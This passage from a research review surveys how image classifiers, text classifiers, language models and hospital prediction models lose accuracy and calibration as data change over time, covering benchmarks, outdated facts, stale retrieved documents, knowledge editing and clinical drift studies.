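| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 2,000 | 9.2 | 70.6% | 69% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 770 | 7.9 | 57.9% | 50% |

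The large convolutional network's accuracy fell from about 92.8% to 79.0%, and the small plain network's fell from 69.3% to 62.3%. The convolutional network lost nearly twice as many points but was still almost 17 points more accurate. However, the plain network started only 19 points above guessing, and it lost a slightly larger share of its lead over guessing than the convolutional network did.

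Holzinger and Colletti attribute the larger losses to period-specific cues, the mechanism behind the two-cue example in the theory. Maps of which pixels most affected the predictions fit this account. For a large convolutional network trained on portraits up to 1970, the influence was concentrated in two small spots at the eyes, while for a plain network it was spread over the whole picture, including the background. But the maps don't show which cue stopped working, and the researchers call their analysis descriptive.

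The experiment did not match the model families for capacity, so the effects of size and design are hard to separate. Among plain networks, the small one lost 7.1 points and the two bigger ones lost over 12, as one would expect if capacity caused the loss. But the large vision transformer lost less than the small one, and less than the small convolutional network, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. The number of parameters alone therefore does not determine how fast a model degrades.

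The finding that frozen encoders degrade gently depends heavily on which training cutoffs go into the average. With training data up to 1944, frozen encoders lost the most accuracy, 21.4 points on average, followed by vision transformers at 20.3, convolutional networks at 16.7 and plain networks at 12.4. With a cutoff of 1978, every family was more accurate on later portraits than on those from 1978. With only the 1905 portraits to learn from, no family did better than guessing on later years. Models that never worked have little accuracy to lose, and early cutoffs like this one make up a large share of the overall averages.

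### Product reviews and scientific papers

The second task was to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, using 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023. The score is the squared error in stars, averaged so that each of the five ratings counts equally, and lower is better. Except for the separate frozen encoders, all the text models start from the same fixed word representations, taken from the language model RoBERTa, but combine them differently. Feed-forward networks average the representations, which discards word order, while recurrent networks process them in sequence.

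Again, the better-fitting models' error rose more but usually stayed lower than the other models'. The small recurrent network's error rose from 0.68 to 0.80, and the small feed-forward network's rose from 0.77 to 0.84. A small transformer had the lowest error on later reviews, 0.776.

Among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, the recurrent networks began slightly ahead of the feed-forward ones, with an average error of 0.86 against 0.88, but fell behind on later reviews, with 1.10 against 0.99. With a training cutoff in early 2023 and less than a year of later data, the two families got worse by almost the same amount and the recurrent networks stayed ahead.

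In the third task, the models classified arXiv preprints submitted from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. The four trained families started with similar average AUROCs, between about 0.972 and 0.981, and lost 0.027 to 0.034 on later papers. Most frozen encoders did about the same. One exception was DeBERTa-v3, which had been the most stable model on the reviews but lost 0.065 here, about twice as much as most of the others. Freezing a pretrained encoder therefore doesn't guarantee stability, even if that encoder was stable on another task.

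The text experiments probably understate the losses in a real deployment. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so a classifier with a nominal cutoff of 2000 already contains information about vocabulary that researchers adopted later, which a team working in 2000 would not have had.

### Outdated model or harder data?

The portraits after 1978 were easier than those from 1978 itself, so a change in score over time can reflect the test cases and not the age of the model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that researchers often mistake harder data for a failure to adapt. Their remedy is to compare an old model with one retrained on the test period:

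g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Here A(t, τ) is the accuracy on period τ of a model trained at time t, and A(τ, τ) is the accuracy of a model trained on data from τ. In the invented matrix, the 2021 model scores 76% on 2023 cases and the model retrained on 2023 data scores 84%, so g is 0.90.

Iovine and colleagues apply a version of this ratio, averaged over several later years, to the same school portraits. Around 1970, one model's accuracy was about 99% on its own period and 77% on the following years. The ratio was about 0.90, which implies that a retrained model would have scored about 86% on those later years. By that estimate, retraining would have recovered about 9 of the 22 points lost.

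Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of six prediction tasks with a fixed split between past and future. To check whether the later cases were simply harder, they trained a second model on data from all periods as a control and tested it on those cases. If the later cases are harder, this model should do badly too.

| Task | Trained and tested on earlier data | Trained on earlier data, tested on later | Trained on all periods, tested on later |
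|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Category of an arXiv paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for death in hospital, where they are AUROCs multiplied by 100. In five of the six tasks, training on all periods recovered most of the loss, so outdated training data was the main cause. For readmission, however, adding recent records lowered the score from 61.3 to 57.2. This drop may be due to chance, since results varied by over three points between training runs, but it contradicts Yao and colleagues' conclusion that the control rules out difficulty as the cause in every task. The control also works only if the later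 cases used for training are excluded from the test set.

Retraining would bring accuracy on the portraits to about 86% according to Iovine and colleagues' ratio, but to 94.6% according to the control. Much of this gap arises because the two studies average over different years. Even the model trained on all periods scored only 78.6% on its worst year, and Yao and colleagues' models were generally more accurate on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. These results and those for the 1978 cutoff suggest that the portraits were harder to classify for a period and then became easier. Longer hair on boys is a plausible reason, though none of these experiments tested it.

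Measured difficulty also depends on the reference model. A model retrained on only one year of portraits may score badly because it has too few examples, which makes the year look harder than it is. A ratio can also rank a less accurate model higher. On satellite images, Iovine and colleagues found that synaptic intelligence, a method that protects old knowledge during updates, kept 80.1% of its achievable accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning kept 75.9% but was slightly more accurate on later images, at 27.1% against 26.8%. The fine-tuned model stayed reliable for five years on average, but under a generous threshold that required it to keep only 60% of the achievable accuracy.

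This problem affects the simulations by Vela and colleagues less. Because launch dates are random, a difficult month is about as likely to raise the error at launch as the error later on. A long-term trend towards harder cases would still look like ageing.

Wild-Time cannot be used to estimate how common degradation is, because Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large, gradual drops. Their abstract gives an average drop of 20%, while the table above implies about 15% of the starting score. They excluded a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because its drop was too sudden. The correlation between predicted and measured binding in that dataset was 0.36 for a model trained on earlier years and 0.72 for one trained on all years, a bigger loss than in any task they kept. They also tested 13 training methods, many designed to cope with shift, and none was consistently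 better than ordinary training.

### Confidence after a shift

Accuracy alone cannot show whether outdated models make more confident errors. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of obtaining probabilities from neural networks as test data moved further from the training data, for instance by blurring or rotating images. Calibration generally worsened as the shift grew. Rescaling the probabilities using data from the training distribution worked well on similar data but helped little under a large shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks performed best under shift. However, most of the shifts were artificial rather than caused by the passage of time.

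Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tracked calibration over time using about 1.35 million loans. They trained boosted decision trees on loans from before 2010 and tested them on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Average expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 |
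| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retraining every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 |

Recalibration reduced the calibration error almost as much as retraining did but did not improve the ranking of borrowers, as expected, because it only adjusts the probabilities. The evidence is limited to one preprint that tested one kind of model on one dataset. The retrained models were also trained on different numbers of loans, so their better ranking may not be due to newer data alone.

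The two studies show that calibration can deteriorate and that recent outcomes can be used to correct much of the deterioration. Neither compared flexible models with simple ones over time, so they don't show whether a complex model becomes overconfident faster than a scoring rule would.

### Which model loses most, and which is best afterwards

In these experiments, the model that lost the most accuracy was often also the most accurate after the loss. People who ask whether complex models "degrade faster" may want to know about either the size of the loss or the accuracy that remains.

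*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) made the strongest earlier case that models keep their ranking when data shifts. It evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks, on both familiar and shifted test data. Nearly all models lost accuracy, but those that were more accurate before the shift were also more accurate after it. For many shifts, the results fell close to a straight line when both accuracy scales were stretched to give differences near 100% more weight. In the image tests that included classical methods, those methods fell on the same line as deep networks, so their simplicity did not make them more robust.

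In one test of a shift over time, Miller and colleagues trained models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, measuring accuracy only in the region where each model did worst. The images came from *WILDS*, a collection by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. Across 162 models, accuracy before the shift explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy after it. Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, found a similar linear trend for data in rows and columns, the form that banks and hospitals use most.

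Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples, then tested them on samples from a new hospital that stained and imaged its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar samples, accuracy on the new ones ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Holzinger and Colletti write that in-distribution accuracy neither guarantees nor predicts robustness over time, but this does not contradict the earlier work, because by robustness they mean a small loss of accuracy. Of their 21 portrait models, the fourteen most accurate within the training period were also the fourteen most accurate on later portraits, in the same order. Higher capacity also helped on the satellite task in Wild-Time, where a ResNet with 18 layers scored 48.0% on later images and one with 50 layers scored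 52.9%.

In the newer experiments, model rankings do reverse at particular cutoffs. For portraits up to 1944, the frozen encoder CLIP-B32 fell from 94.3% to 69.9%, while the large plain network fell from 87.9% to 74.6% and ended up ahead. At the longest gaps, all the portrait models came close to guessing, and the early leaders lost their advantage. A high score today is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a model that will be updated soon, but a much poorer one for choosing a model that must run for decades.

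The size of the drop in accuracy is more useful for deciding when to retrain. The large convolutional network was almost 14 points less accurate on later portraits than on those from its training period, while the small plain network was 7 points less accurate. The large network was still the better choice without retraining, but retraining could also improve it more.

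## Tests of language models on facts that have changed

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. The model learns facts from this training, because completing a sentence such as "The mayor of the town is" requires a name. When the town elects someone else, the correct completion of the same sentence changes, which is an example of concept drift.

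### How a model comes to give an outdated answer

Suppose Larsen was mayor of a town for eight years, until Okoye took office in late 2023. Developers collect their training text in 2024, and it includes 1,000 sentences that name the mayor. Old articles stay online after an election, so 900 of these sentences name Larsen and only 100 name Okoye. If nothing else in the sentences separates the two periods, training sets the probability p of "Larsen" to the value that minimises

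−900 ln p − 100 ln(1 − p)

The minimum is at p = 0.9, Larsen's share of the sentences. A program that always prints the most probable answer will therefore name Larsen every time, without showing the 10% probability for Okoye. The model's 90% confidence in Larsen matches the training text but is wrong about the town. Nothing in the weights marks the 900 sentences as out of date, since each was true when someone wrote it.

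If the developers had collected the text before the election, no sentence would name Okoye as mayor, and the model would give Larsen a probability close to 100%. A careful person with the same information would be less sure. If the town replaces its mayor in half of its elections, and one election has taken place since the developers collected the text, Larsen has a 50% chance of still being mayor.

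These numbers are invented, and real training text contains many dates that help a model tell one period from another. But it does contain far more about the past than about the most recent months.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Early research on outdated language models measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* (2021) that perplexity rose on text from after the training period.

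Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used perplexity to work out how old a model's knowledge is. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and identified the month whose versions a model predicted best. They call this month the effective cutoff. It can differ from the stated cutoff, and a single model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, news and tax law.

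| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Versions that the model predicts best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020, included three times | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None added deliberately | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff is almost four years earlier than the date of its Wikipedia copy. Much of its training text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and even a recent release contains many old pages. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles on other sites remained in the data.

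Removing duplicates from the training data can make a model's knowledge older. A version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data had an earlier effective cutoff because deduplication had removed the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia. Larger models did not have more recent knowledge when the training data stayed the same. Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion parameters all had the same effective cutoff, as did LLaMA models with 7 billion to 65 billion.

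Perplexity shows which version of an article a model predicts best, but the model's answers to questions could reflect more recent facts. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested this with 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

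The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2, meaning they trained it further, on a small set of questions with 2022 answers. They favoured questions that the model had already answered correctly in some of ten attempts. On questions from other Wikipedia pages, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62% in relative terms. The fine-tuning examples did not contain those answers, so Llama 2 must have learned many of the newer facts in its original training without giving them as its first answer. In the mayor example, fine-tuning would raise the 10% for Okoye above the 90% for Larsen.

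### Questions whose answers change

The most direct way to test a language model on changed facts is to ask it about them. For *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) wrote 600 questions, some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises, and committed to updating the answers regularly. The updates take continual manual work, which limits the number of questions.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) automated the process by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia. A small language model picks out the edits that change a fact, with 96.8% accuracy, and a larger one writes a question with the current and outdated answers. The collection has 96,124 questions. Because it includes the outdated answers, researchers can tell an answer that used to be correct from an ordinary mistake.

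Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, until later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. The researchers gave 12 models questions about the medical reversals. All 12 scored at or near 100% on reversals that predated their training by years, but accuracy on recent reversals was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 64% for Llama-3.1-8B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference in accuracy between old and recent reversals was statistically significant for 10 of the 12 models.

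The old and recent reversals involve different questions, so the recent ones may be harder. Claude Opus 4.5 is much newer than GPT-4o, so its higher score may come from more recent training data as well as greater ability.

### Questions from daily news

*Daily Oracle* is a test that generates questions from each day's news articles. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) used it to test models on 16,783 true-or-false questions and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. One question is about the starting price of a Google phone as of May 2024. A model whose training data include the event can answer from memory, while an older model has to forecast it. The test therefore measures how useful old knowledge is for understanding new events, but doesn't directly measure how often models repeat expired facts.

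Over the period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The headline drops of 21.55% and 11.33% are relative to the starting scores; the absolute drops are about 14 and 7 percentage points.

| Model and stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
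| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5, September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |

These multiple-choice scores resemble the results for school portraits, where the more accurate networks usually lost more points but stayed ahead. GPT-4 lost 19 points in four years and Llama 3 8B lost fewer than 6, but GPT-4 was still more accurate in 2024. On true-or-false questions, however, GPT-4's lead of almost five points over Llama 3 8B disappeared.

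Each year has new questions, so a lower score may also mean that the questions became harder. Comparing models on the same questions helps separate the two causes. GPT-4's largest yearly drop, 10.4 points, came in 2023, the year of its cutoff, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped 5 points. In 2024, the year of Claude's cutoff, Claude dropped 7.5 points and GPT-4 dropped 4.7. GPT-3.5, with a cutoff in late 2021, had its largest drop in 2022. Llama 3 8B does not fit the pattern, but the results for the other three suggest that the age of the training data matters.

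Harder questions may explain some of the remaining decline in accuracy. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article that contained the answer, accuracy reached around 90%, but most models still did worse on more recent articles. The researchers attribute this to outdated internal representations of language, but the later questions may also have been harder to answer from their articles. The researchers used different models to write and filter questions after September 2024.

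### Code for a particular library version

Programming gives a stricter test, because a computer can run the answer. Software libraries change the names and arguments of their functions from one version to the next. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems that each require a specific version of one of 26 libraries. In one, GPT-4o mini had to write code to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library. The code failed because it used an argument called "bw", which that version had replaced with two others.

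Without tools or a second attempt, the best models solved 48% to 51% of the problems. The models dated from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores do not cover the newest ones. The library versions dated from 2014 to 2023, and Misra and colleagues deliberately chose versions within most models' training periods. Many failures therefore came from models choosing the wrong version from several in their training data, much as Llama 2 gave old answers even though it had learned newer ones. The benchmark does not test how well models use a library released after their training.

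Problems that required a newly added feature were the hardest, with success rates of 25% to 50%. This fits the mayor example, because programmers have had the least time to write about new features.

Supplying documentation raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 58.5%, although the search found only about half of the relevant documents. Letting the model see the error from a failed test and try again raised the rate to 63.4%. An outdated answer about a mayor produces no error message, but outdated code often does, so a programmer or a model can notice the problem and fix it.

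### Confidence and refusals

A model has no stored answer to a question about who won a prize awarded after its training cutoff, and it may decline to answer. But when a fact has changed, the training data already contains an outdated answer, and that answer can have a high probability, as Larsen's did.

Ouyang and colleagues tested three models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. When a search found no relevant passage, the models tended to answer "Unknown" or "Unsure". When it found only outdated passages, they often gave confident wrong answers. The passages influenced these answers, so the experiment does not show how confident the models would have been when answering from memory alone.

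Refusal rates also differ greatly between models. Dai and colleagues told every model to give a definite answer, but Mixtral 8x7B still declined 14% to 28% of questions, far more than most of the others. It declined 3% to 15% when given retrieved news articles, and 0.5% to 4.2% when given the article containing the answer. Because the researchers counted refusals as errors, Mixtral scored only 36% on true-or-false questions in 2024, which is well below chance and the same score a model would get by declining 28% of the questions and guessing the rest.

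Ouyang and colleagues score a correct answer as 1, an expression of uncertainty as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. A model scores 40% if it gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and expresses uncertainty on the other 20. If it had guessed wrongly on those last 20, it would have scored 20%. This scoring is a better measure for users who would rather have no answer than a false one.

Neither test recorded the probabilities that models gave to their answers, so neither can show whether a model is 95% or 55% sure that Larsen is still mayor. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, came closer to measuring this by predicting how long each fact is likely to remain true. The name of a city's mayor might stay correct for four years, and a mountain's height for centuries. Using these predictions to discard short-lived facts improved calibration on questions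 about the period after training, which suggests that the models were too confident without them.

Research on when models should decline questions whose answers depend on time is at an early stage. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of such refusals.

### Retrieval and outdated pages

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, models followed an up-to-date document 97% to 100% of the time, so a current page naming Okoye as mayor would nearly always correct the model's answer.

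But models also follow outdated documents. Ahmed and colleagues selected questions that a model had answered correctly without help, then added a short document with the old recommendation and its year. The old document changed 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers to wrong ones, and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. These figures are based on only about 50 questions per model.

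With this instruction, the rates for four open models ranged from 17% to 91% across medicine, law, software and platform rules. They were lowest for software and highest for medicine, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. In a separate stress test, high accuracy from memory offered little protection. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without retrieval, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

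The highest rates partly reflect the models following an instruction in the prompt to trust the document over their own knowledge. The 30% and 37% rates are closer to what would be expected in ordinary use, though a one-line document also lacks many of the clues on a real web page.

Ouyang and colleagues used Wikipedia passages, each marked with the date of its last edit. They told the models the current date and instructed them to prefer the newest information. Performance still fell by at least 20% when the search returned an outdated passage alongside the current one. In one case the score fell to −2.77%, meaning the model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

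Old news articles caused a similar problem in Daily Oracle. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its knowledge cutoff than with no articles. Newer articles improved its accuracy considerably, but its scores still declined over time.

A publication date does not show when a recommendation stopped applying. To test how much this matters, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document under two different current dates, one before and one after the recommendation was replaced. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also gave the recommendation's expiry date, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when the expiry date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. The smaller models improved less.

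Ahmed and colleagues then swapped the internal values for the current date between the two versions of a prompt. This moved the gap between the two answers' scores by 23.08 in the Qwen model and 7.82 in the Llama model. Swapping the values for the document's publication date, which was the same in both versions, moved it by 0.04 and 0.03. So the larger models can compare a current date with an expiry date and act on the result, but they often don't have the expiry date. A page from 2022 naming Larsen would be much less misleading if the archive added that Larsen left office in 2023.

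When documents have no expiry dates, a search program can still rank newer ones higher. In tests of this ranking with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when documents had no dates at all, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

### Editing single facts in the weights

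A language model has no written rule that a person can correct by hand, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which changes one answer by altering some of the model's weights or adding a small module. Published success rates were around 96%, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that much of this success came from how researchers had tested the edits.

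Suppose an editor changes the mayor's name to "Grace Okoye". The usual test uses a question worded exactly like the edit. It supplies "Grace" before checking whether the model continues with "Okoye", so a mistake in the first word cannot affect the second. It also cuts off the answer after the correct number of words and gives partial credit for partly correct names. In real use, the model has to produce the whole name and stop by itself.

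Many edited models kept generating text after they had answered the question. One correctly named the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating the name, and others added irrelevant or false statements. When Llama 3 8B was edited with a method called ROME, 78.3% of its answers were correct if the researchers cut them off at the right length, but 55.6% were correct if the model had to stop by itself.

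Yang and colleagues tested six methods on questions that each model had originally answered wrongly. FT-M fine-tunes part of the model, MEND trains another network to calculate the change, and ROME and MEMIT find and alter weights associated with the fact. GRACE and WISE store the new information in added modules. The results for Llama 2 7B Chat were:

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
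|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |

In the realistic test, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the average success rate across three models fell to 9.3%. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other five methods averaged about 3%. But FT-M preserved only 7.2% of Llama 2's unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all of them but hardly changed the answers it was meant to correct.

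Later edits also damaged earlier ones. When the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five groups of 20, success on the first group started high and fell sharply as they added the other groups. MEMIT did better when they made all the edits at once, but on Llama 3 8B no combination of method and group size reached 30% success after 1,000 edits.

Newer methods may hold up better. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that its method, LocFT-BF, still worked after 100,000 edits, while the general abilities of models edited with two rival methods declined sharply after 20,000. *HiEdit* (2026) reports improvements over earlier methods across 8,000 successive edits. It also found that some rival methods preserved unrelated facts largely by failing to make the requested changes, a fault that Yang and colleagues also found in GRACE. Both papers evaluate their own methods,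 so independent tests under realistic conditions would be more convincing.

*WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared editing with alternatives on large numbers of factual updates. Retrieval performed far better than specialised editing methods but needed more computation per answer. Continuing to fine-tune the model on new facts also worked better than editing, with the same computation per answer. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), a critique of editing, likewise recommends supplying current information with the question. For a developer with thousands of changed facts, the better-supported choices are therefore to maintain a collection of current documents or to pay for further training.

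## Long-term observation of prediction models in hospitals

Most of the longest records of ageing models come from hospitals. Hospitals store the date and time of each measurement, so researchers can reconstruct the data a model would have had about a patient on a particular day. Staff later record whether the patient died or developed a complication, because they need that information for care and billing. Hospitals also tend to leave their models unchanged. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes revisions as rare and usually made at an arbitrary time, or after an outside check has found the predictions to be wrong. This is bad for patients, but it lets researchers study the same model over many years.

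Some of the records come from systems that doctors were using. Others come from replays like the one at Perth, which leave out the effects of late data and of doctors acting on the predictions.

### Four live systems

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their alert thresholds during that time. Each cell with three values gives the results for the test before launch, the first six months of use, and the period after that, in that order. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection.

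| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Delay before the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| B | Sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
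| D | An adverse outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

The falling slopes mean the predictions became overconfident. If System A's final slope of 0.71 were its only fault, a predicted risk of 2% would correspond to an actual risk of about 6%. Errors at this low end matter on a ward because most patients have low scores, which staff may find reassuring. System A's calibration intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36, a sign that its predicted risks had become too high on average.

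In Systems A and B, AUROC hardly changed in the first six months, while calibration clearly worsened. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails first. System D does not fit this conclusion well, because it lost the most AUROC (0.07) but ended with the best calibration slope.

Some of the drop between the pre-launch scores and those from the first six months may reflect the move into live use rather than ageing, because the pre-launch scores come from past data. The later fall in System A's slope, from 0.88 to 0.71, is better evidence of ageing because both values come from live use. The decline also looks gradual. Averaged over the four systems, the slope was 0.08 below its validation value over the first three months of use, 0.11 below over the first six and 0.14 below over the first nine.

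### Missing inputs and late outcomes

A live model can use only the data available when it runs. In Systems A and B, a growing share of the expected inputs was missing at that moment, mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. If a model treats a missing blood result as normal, it wrongly gives a low score to a very ill patient whose result is still in the laboratory. This error can occur without any change in the disease or the patients.

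Kopanitsa compared the calibration slope with several possible causes over time, using standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0 means no association, and a negative one means the slope was lower when the problem was worse. The coefficients for missing inputs ranged from −0.21 in System D to −0.42 in System A. The coefficient for late data was −0.35 in System A but only −0.08 in System C, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The coefficients for changes in patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and none was distinguishable from chance.

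These associations do not establish a cause. Missing inputs and miscalibration increased over the same months, so they would correlate even if something else, such as new record-keeping software, drove both. The evidence also comes from one author and one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the results against other reports on the same products. Kopanitsa calls the work a "conceptual and methodological contribution" and warns against treating its rates of decline as universal.

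The practical argument for monitoring inputs is stronger than the causal one. A hospital can count missing inputs the same day, but it has to wait for outcomes. If System C had gone wrong on 1 March, the first diagnoses that could reveal the problem would have arrived between mid-March and the end of April.

Staff need enough cases to distinguish a fault from chance variation. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. A clinic that scores 500 patients a month for a condition affecting 2% of them would need ten months to collect 100 cases, even if it learned every outcome immediately. Kopanitsa therefore recommends treating missing and late inputs as the first warning and using outcomes to confirm it, but does not report how often such warnings would be false alarms.

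### Seven models over nine years

Kopanitsa followed one model for each task, so the study cannot show whether a simpler or more flexible model would have lasted longer. The best hospital evidence on that question is an older study, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). Davis, Lasko and colleagues used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during their stay. The models included several kinds of regression, a random forest and a neural network, and the researchers tested each one on data from each of the next nine years.

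All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but all seven came to overpredict kidney injury. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models and stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Those two models also remained well calibrated over a wider range of risks, which covered more of the admissions.

The flexible models did better than regression, which is the opposite of what Hand's argument for simple models would lead one to expect. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that still predicted 7.7% on average would have been about a quarter too high. Meanwhile the patients got older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. A regression that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each of these would have raised its predictions as the true rate fell. Davis and colleagues linked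 the growing overprediction to the falling rate, and the differences between methods to concept drift, meaning a change in how the inputs related to kidney injury. It is less clear why the flexible models did better. They may have picked up combinations of inputs whose relation to kidney injury stayed the same, but this is conjecture.

*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison for death within 30 days, starting from 2006 admissions. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis that covers both outcomes, concludes that regressions need checking and updating more often than the machine learning models do. But for mortality, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest, so a simple model can remain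 stable if its developers fit it cautiously.

Other data suggest the opposite. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmission by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression had calibration slopes close to 1 in later periods, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, meaning they were more overconfident. However, overfitting can produce slopes below 1 from the start, so these figures alone don't show that the tree models lost calibration faster.

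Among studies of hospital records, the kidney study is still the closest to the laboratory comparisons of model families, because it tested every model on the same patients in the same years. It covers only one health system. It also ran the models on past records rather than on wards, so it doesn't show how each method performs when a test result arrives hours late.

### A simple score that became too pessimistic

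EuroSCORE, a regression model that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, shows how out of date such a model can become. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, its developers used data on 13,302 patients in eight European countries, collected between September and December 1995. Surgeons could use the full logistic regression or a shorter version that added up points. The score became available in 1999, when its data were already more than three years old.

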